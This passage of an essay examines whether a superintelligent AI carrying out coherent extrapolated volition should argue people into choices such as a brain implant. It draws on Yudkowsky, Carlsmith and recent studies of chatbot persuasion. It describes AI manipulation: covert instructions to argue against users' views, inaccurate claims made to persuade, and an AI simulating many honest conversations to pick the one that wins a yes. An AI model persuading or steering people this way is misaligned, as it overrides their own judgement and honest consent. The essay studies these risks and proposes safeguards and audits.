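Yudkowsky would rather a CEV "shut up and help" than argue. When a reader asked what would happen if someone disagreed with a CEV, he guessed that if it argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, this "would hurt us". CEV is meant to extrapolate people who work out their own philosophies. He fears that if people got used to asking the machine instead, they would one day find they had no other way to answer a question. He sees no obligation to move his opinions towards a CEV's, because he needs to make his own decisions in order to grow up.

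This would spare Ben the pressure, but he could still end up with the implant. If extrapolated humanity decided that everyone should have a fast mind, a CEV that took this advice would fit the implant without telling him why. Yudkowsky's rule that Fred's protest settles the matter between friends also assumes that Fred has heard the argument. And Yudkowsky is worried about a whole species handing over its thinking, which Ana would hardly be doing by learning one fact about an implant.

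### Insight or mind-hacking

Suppose the AI argues for the implant and Ben comes to want it. He may have understood something, or the AI may have found words that act on him like a drug. *On the limits of idealized values* considers a test that Carlsmith discussed with Carl Shulman, which is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a fiery orator could convince you of anything, you should not be impressed that he convinced you of this particular thing.

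Suppose an AI could convince 90 in 100 refusers when the implant would suit them, and also 90 in 100 when it wouldn't. Ben's new enthusiasm would then be no evidence that the implant would suit him. If the AI could convince only 30 in 100 when the implant wouldn't suit them, his enthusiasm would triple the odds that it would suit him.

Carlsmith finds the test inadequate. It can condemn too much, because people love their home towns and families but would have loved different ones had they grown up elsewhere. It can also permit too much, since some messages might reprogram people through their content. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too would call it brainwashing before reading it and a more compelling vision of life afterwards.

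In another of his examples, people who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine come to regard that time as the highest good. The machine rewards the brain strongly, but in the same kind of way as travel or romantic love. Similarly, a week's free trial of the implant could leave Ben enthusiastic without showing whether he had learned something or only acquired a taste for it.

My numbers also assume that there is a fact about what suits Ben, which his enthusiasm may or may not reflect. If what suits him depends on what he would value after some idealization, the AI has to decide whether that idealization includes the persuasive conversation, and it can't use the test to decide this.

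### How persuasive AI already is

Researchers have measured how well AI changes people's opinions on public policy and their willingness to give small sums to charity. They haven't tested whether AI can persuade people to accept enhancement, and if someone's opinion of a policy shifts by 13 points on a 100-point scale, that doesn't mean they would agree to brain surgery.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, people rated a UK policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in points, relative to people who chatted about a non-political topic.

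| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Extra coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, didn't significantly improve their results. The result most relevant to Ben is that 48% of the people who started out opposed to the policy ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers from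 a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It sent messages of almost 300 words at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had already found that chatbots persuade mainly through information. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot. Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, but also less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations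 of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

People are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. Still, the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the 2025 team told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but changed no more minds.

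All these people had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who hadn't. They gave 3,160 US voters a general-purpose chatbot, and after four weeks they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

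The smaller number shouldn't reassure Ben too much, because the chatbot found an opening in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its targets never heard the argument. An AI that helped Ben with his research could mention the implant every time he forgot something. But the people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and were no more affected by it.

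The open conversations are more worrying. They moved supporters of a basic income against it and opponents towards it, by 0.42 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively. The chatbot presumably used different arguments on each side, so this isn't quite Carlsmith's orator. But if a system can move people in either direction, its success in moving them is weak evidence about the policy's merits.

### Rules for arguing

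The obvious rule is that the AI must tell Ben only the truth. This would rule out much of what present chatbots say when told to persuade, but if falsehoods add nothing to persuasion, an honest AI could be just as hard to resist. A stricter rule would require the AI to give Ben the best case for refusing as well as the best case for accepting. Counting the claims on each side wouldn't be enough to check this, because the AI could pair its strongest points for accepting with weak ones for refusing. It would be easier to check that the AI sends only short messages at a human pace. That restriction reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a coached debater, though a coached debater is still a formidable opponent for someone who came to the clinic just to talk.

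Disclosing the AI's purpose reduces its influence but doesn't eliminate it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can have a motive to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48%. Also telling participants which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference. People in the experiment by Velez and colleagues rated the open conversation as far more of an attempt to persuade them than an ordinary chat, but it still persuaded them.

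Warnings may also make people resist what they ought to hear. In *Train Yourself as an LLM (2026)*, about 15 minutes of role-playing the training of a language model made people equally harder to persuade in ethical and unethical scenarios. Ana already distrusts the clinic, and a label stating that the AI aims to change her mind could strengthen a false belief.

A right not to hear the argument would protect Ben completely if he used it, but it would also let Ana keep her mistake. A reasonable compromise is for the AI to tell Ana once that it has evidence about dementia and let her decide whether to look at it. Ben could refuse even that much, as he might refuse to learn how many points the implant would add to his test scores.

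Without such a right, there should at least be a limit on repeated attempts. Suppose each conversation independently has a 5% chance of getting a yes from Ben. After a year of weekly conversations, there is a 93% chance that he has said yes at least once (1 − 0.95⁵²). Ben has to refuse every time, but the AI needs only one yes because it stops asking after the operation. The real chances wouldn't be independent, and someone who has refused forty times may have become more resolute. But the imbalance would remain, and one way to reduce it is to question Ben's acceptance as many times as the AI questioned his refusal.

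Ben could also have an independent adviser. A human adviser would probably lose the argument to the AI, if world champions do. Another AI could match the first, but only if it had different aims and a different maker, and Ben might then be choosing between two arguments he couldn't judge. An adviser may be more useful for spotting what the first AI left out than for arguing the other side.

The evidence for a delay is better than the evidence for most of these rules. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A month is probably too short, since the 2025 team found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the clinic waited most of a year, with the AI silent on the subject, and operated only if Ben then asked again, much of the effect of mere persuasion might wear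 off. Some real insights would fade too, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, though Ben could reread his notes. A superintelligence might also produce lasting changes, which a waiting period would not remove.

### True arguments chosen because they work

Even if the AI follows all of these rules, it still has to choose what to tell Ben from what may be thousands of true things about the implant. It could simulate a thousand honest conversations with its model of him, then hold the one that ended in a yes. If only one honest conversation in a hundred would win him over, it is almost certain to find one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996). It might wait for an evening when he is tired and his work has gone badly, then mention a patient of his who died waiting for a cure. Everything it said would be true, and he might even have thought of it himself. But he would still have refused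 after 99 in 100 honest conversations, so his yes would be due more to the AI's search than to his own views about the implant.

The 2025 experiments included a crude version of this. At each turn, a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from 12 or 20 candidates. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models and about 0.6 to that of the leading commercial ones. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than a point. So the AI systems in those experiments were not very good at finding the argument that works on a particular person. A superintelligence able to carry out CEV might be, since it would have the detailed model of Ben that Yudkowsky has in mind for predicting that he would accept on reflection, and the same model would help it find the words to persuade him now.

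A rule that the AI must be truthful doesn't govern which true things it chooses to say. A better rule would forbid it to choose its words by their predicted effect on Ben's answer. It could instead choose them by their relevance to his question, as a good reference librarian does, and it should accept a no as readily as a yes. Nobody could tell from the transcript whether the AI had followed this rule. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could audit chatbots by watching for changes in how they answer the same prompts. Auditors could similarly compare what the AI tells refusers with what it tells people who have already accepted. If refusers heard mainly about cures and the others heard nothing about the loss of struggle, the AI would be steering people.

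Even an AI that didn't care whether Ben accepted might foresee his answer. If he would accept after hearing about the cures first and refuse after hearing about the struggle first, the AI would know before it began which answer it was about to produce. It could toss a coin to set the order so that it wasn't making Ben's decision, but chance would then make part of it. Ben could avoid that by asking his own questions in his own order, provided he knew what to ask.
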